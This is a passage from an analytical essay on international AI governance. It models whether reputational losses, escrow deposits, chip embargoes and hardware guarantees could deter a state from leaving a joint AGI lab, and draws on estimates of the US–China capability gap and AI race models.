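| 0.05 | 20 years | 93 |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 59 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 25 |
| 0.50 | 2 years | 9 |

Even a 5 per cent chance each year of a decisive lead halves the deterrent. The same formula applies to direct sanctions and lost membership benefits if they are also spread over many years and a decisive lead would make them harmless.

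In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) reach a similar conclusion about a different promise. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Repeated dealings hold a state to its promises only if other states will later be able to punish it for breaking them. A state with what Patell and Guest call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it can indefinitely get its way through every kind of power, might have no punishment to fear.

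They think some loss would remain, because even a dominant country might rather be admired for its prosperity than feared as a tyrant. If a tenth of the loss in the example remained, the limit at p = 0.5 would be about 27 instead of 9.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, in which the first country to build AGI that obeys it dominates all others in every field. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. If a first strike had a one in ten chance of disarming the enemy, and the attacker would otherwise lose 100 to retaliation, the attacker could expect to gain only if the prize were worth more than 900, even with no other losses from the strike. In this model, the loser of the AGI race cannot retaliate, so the winner does not have that reason to hold back.

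The formula may set the limit too low, because it assumes that p never changes. If p is 50 per cent a year for three years and zero after that, the limit is about 28. A temporary lead also weakens the deterrent less than a permanent one. Suppose a state is certain to need no partners for five years, starting next year. If the others still hold its departure against it when the lead ends, its losses from then on are worth 147 today.

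Doubt about whether a decisive lead is possible helps even more. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a lead is impossible, and a 50 per cent chance that it is possible and has a 50 per cent chance of happening each year. The expected loss from leaving is then halfway between 190 and 9, or about 100. Putting the average yearly chance of 25 per cent into the formula would give only 25, which is too low because it ignores the possibility that reputation will keep its full value for ever. Patell and Guest stress that nobody knows whether AI could give a country such an advantage, not least because it would have to make nuclear retaliation tolerable.

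### Penalties that fall at once

A penalty imposed on the day a state leaves counts in full, because neither d nor p reduces it. If the state in the example forfeited 100 on leaving, the limit at p = 0.5 would rise from 9 to 109. To raise the limit that far through yearly losses, the others would have to take about 120 a year from the state instead of 10.

Sanctions that arrive late lose this advantage. The UN took three years and nine months to impose its first sanction on North Korea. With d = 0.95 and p = 0.5, a sanction that slow keeps only about 6 per cent of its weight.

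Patell and Guest suggest holding a deposit in escrow. A country hands over valuable assets in advance and gets them back only if it keeps its promise, so the penalty doesn't depend on other countries being willing to punish it afterwards. They consider this one of the more promising ways to make a commitment believable, but governments have hardly ever tried anything like it. Members of a joint lab could put up a deposit when they join, or agree to forfeit their shares if they leave.

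Even a large deposit may not keep a state in the lab if it expects leaving to help it gain a decisive lead, because that expectation raises G, the gain from leaving. Suppose the state values such a lead at 2,000 and believes that leaving would make it 10 percentage points more likely to get one. That adds 200 to G, so the threat of forfeiting 100 will not stop it. Money may be an especially weak deposit, since a country that expected AI to make it many times richer could be willing to lose even a vast sum.

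Measures that take away the means of getting ahead are more promising, because they reduce the gain from leaving. If splitting the model weights meant that leaving would raise the state's chance of a decisive lead by only 2 percentage points, that increase would add 40 to the gain, and the forfeit of 100 could be enough to keep the state in the lab. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips with built-in devices for upholding AI agreements. It suggests that if a brief violation could give one state a decisive advantage before the others responded, making the hardware follow agreed rules could be more stable than only verifying what states do.

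*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how much can depend on the speed of the response to a breach. In the paper's game, the United States and China agree to pause frontier AI, and either may secretly resume. If a secret advance goes undetected for too long, the game ends and no later punishment is possible, so reputation after the breach plays no part. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if the other catches it in time and starts racing too.

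If a cheating state has a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. If the chance is any higher, complying is the better choice. These payoffs are illustrative. At the 32 per cent threshold, a state that cheated would still succeed about two times in three.

The time available for a response also shrinks during a pause, because both countries go on installing chips and a country that breaks the pause later can move faster. Gan starts with the follower needing 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months. If a state openly left a joint lab, the remaining members would not have to detect its departure, but they would still have to agree on a response and carry it out before that state got too far ahead. They would have less time the longer the lab had helped its members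 build up their own computing power.

### Why a leading state might still need the others

The case for reputation is stronger than the formula suggests if even the leading state depends on other countries, as it does for chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each nuclear-related item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. MacAskill chose the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founding members because they are essential to making chips.

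A chip embargo could also hurt quickly. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If so, a country cut off from new chips would after a year have a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had. This loss comes early enough for p to matter little. But the country's existing chips would keep working, and suppliers would be giving up some of their biggest customers. Suppliers would be more likely to keep up the embargo if they feared for their own safety than if they only wanted to force the country back into the lab.

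Governments would find it harder to withhold talent by decree, but researchers may stay away by choice. MacAskill expects that those from other countries might become nervous about helping the United States build AGI if that would leave it wholly dominant, and that some of the best Americans might be reluctant to work for a government project. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the flow of AI talent to the United States has already dropped by 89 per cent. A leading state that broke with its partners could lose more researchers, though this would matter less as AI became able to do more AI research by itself.

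Trade would probably remain worth having too. Economists have long argued that a country gains from trade even if it can make everything better than its partners, because it can concentrate on what it does best. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power by using it for particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and sometimes this might not work. In the meantime, it would still benefit from having customers and suppliers abroad who trusted it.

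Rivals might also react before the leaver had gained anything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that a country at risk of being left behind might turn to sabotage or even missile strikes, and that current cybersecurity cannot stop states from stealing models. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single round of the contest between the United States and China as a Prisoners' Dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other.

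These dangers give reputation a role that p does not weaken. Patell and Guest note that a record of restraint makes a state's reassurances easier to believe. A country that left a joint lab to build AGI alone would damage that record just when its rivals were deciding whether to attack its data centres. The penalty would come early, while the country was still vulnerable. However, the likelihood of an attack is very uncertain, and the specialists Patell and Guest cite disagree widely about it.

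Fear of an accident would also reduce the gain from leaving. If leaving to race alone raised the chance of losing control of AI by 2 percentage points, and the state put the harm from that at 10,000, the expected harm would be 200. That would cancel the benefit of a 10-percentage-point better chance at a lead worth 2,000. This could deter a state even if no one would punish or distrust it for leaving, provided its government took the risk seriously.

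### How far ahead is the leader?

The size of p depends on how large a lead one country could get and how long it could keep it. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that held the top score between 2023 and late 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months.

Other sources describe a much closer race. The Next Web reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7 per cent by spring 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record.

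A small gap in scores can still mean a lag of many months. In December 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, about 5 per cent less than the 152.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8, had come out in April, seven and a half months before DeepSeek's model. The lag in months is the better measure here because it indicates how long a country could act before its rivals caught up.

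The gap may also widen again. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

Faster progress makes each month of lead more valuable. Between April and November 2025, the best score in Epoch's data rose from 146.8 to 154.0, about one point a month. In 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of 8 points and four months behind the frontier, which implies that the frontier has been advancing about two points a month. A seven-month lead would now equal about 14 points, twice as many as in 2025.

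Some people think a lead of this length could be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI began to improve itself rapidly. In those months, one country might go from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable than them. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes a slower route, in which a country earns more by using better AI and reinvests the money in improving it further. Once this cycle is strong enough, RAND argues, rivals can no longer catch up through competition or changes of policy.

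The historical record counts against a lasting lead. According to a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded as others learned and copied. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI which would overwhelm a country with today's systems might not overwhelm one whose systems were only slightly behind. Gan's model also includes a strong catch-up effect. At the start, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, though this figure is calculated from the assumed lead and catch-up time, not measured.

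These gaps do not justify a p near 0.5 for any country today. Others still seem able to close a lead of seven months, with free models only four months behind the best. But the faster AI improves, the less safe it is to assume that they will always have time to catch up, and even a p of 10 per cent a year leaves less than a third of the original deterrent. p is also far higher for the United States, and perhaps China, than for any other likely member.

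A government decides whether to leave based on its own estimate of p. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for RAND, warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race. A leader convinced that months would be decisive would ignore a loss of reputation ten years away, even if that belief was mistaken.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (G. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, because a little less caution could decide who wins. When the gap is wider, the leader may prefer to pause while the state behind races to overtake it. Both are more willing to pause if uncontrolled AI would be more harmful or if the winner's advantage would be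 smaller.

This is awkward for a lab that gives every member the same AI system. Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, the United States and China would be level when one of them left, and a head start of a few months could look very valuable to both. One remedy that follows from the model is to make winning alone less valuable. A country has less to fear from a rival's success if it is sure to share in the profits and remain safe from attack. MacAskill's plan offers similar assurances to countries that do not train frontier AI, but they would have to trust the winner to honour them.
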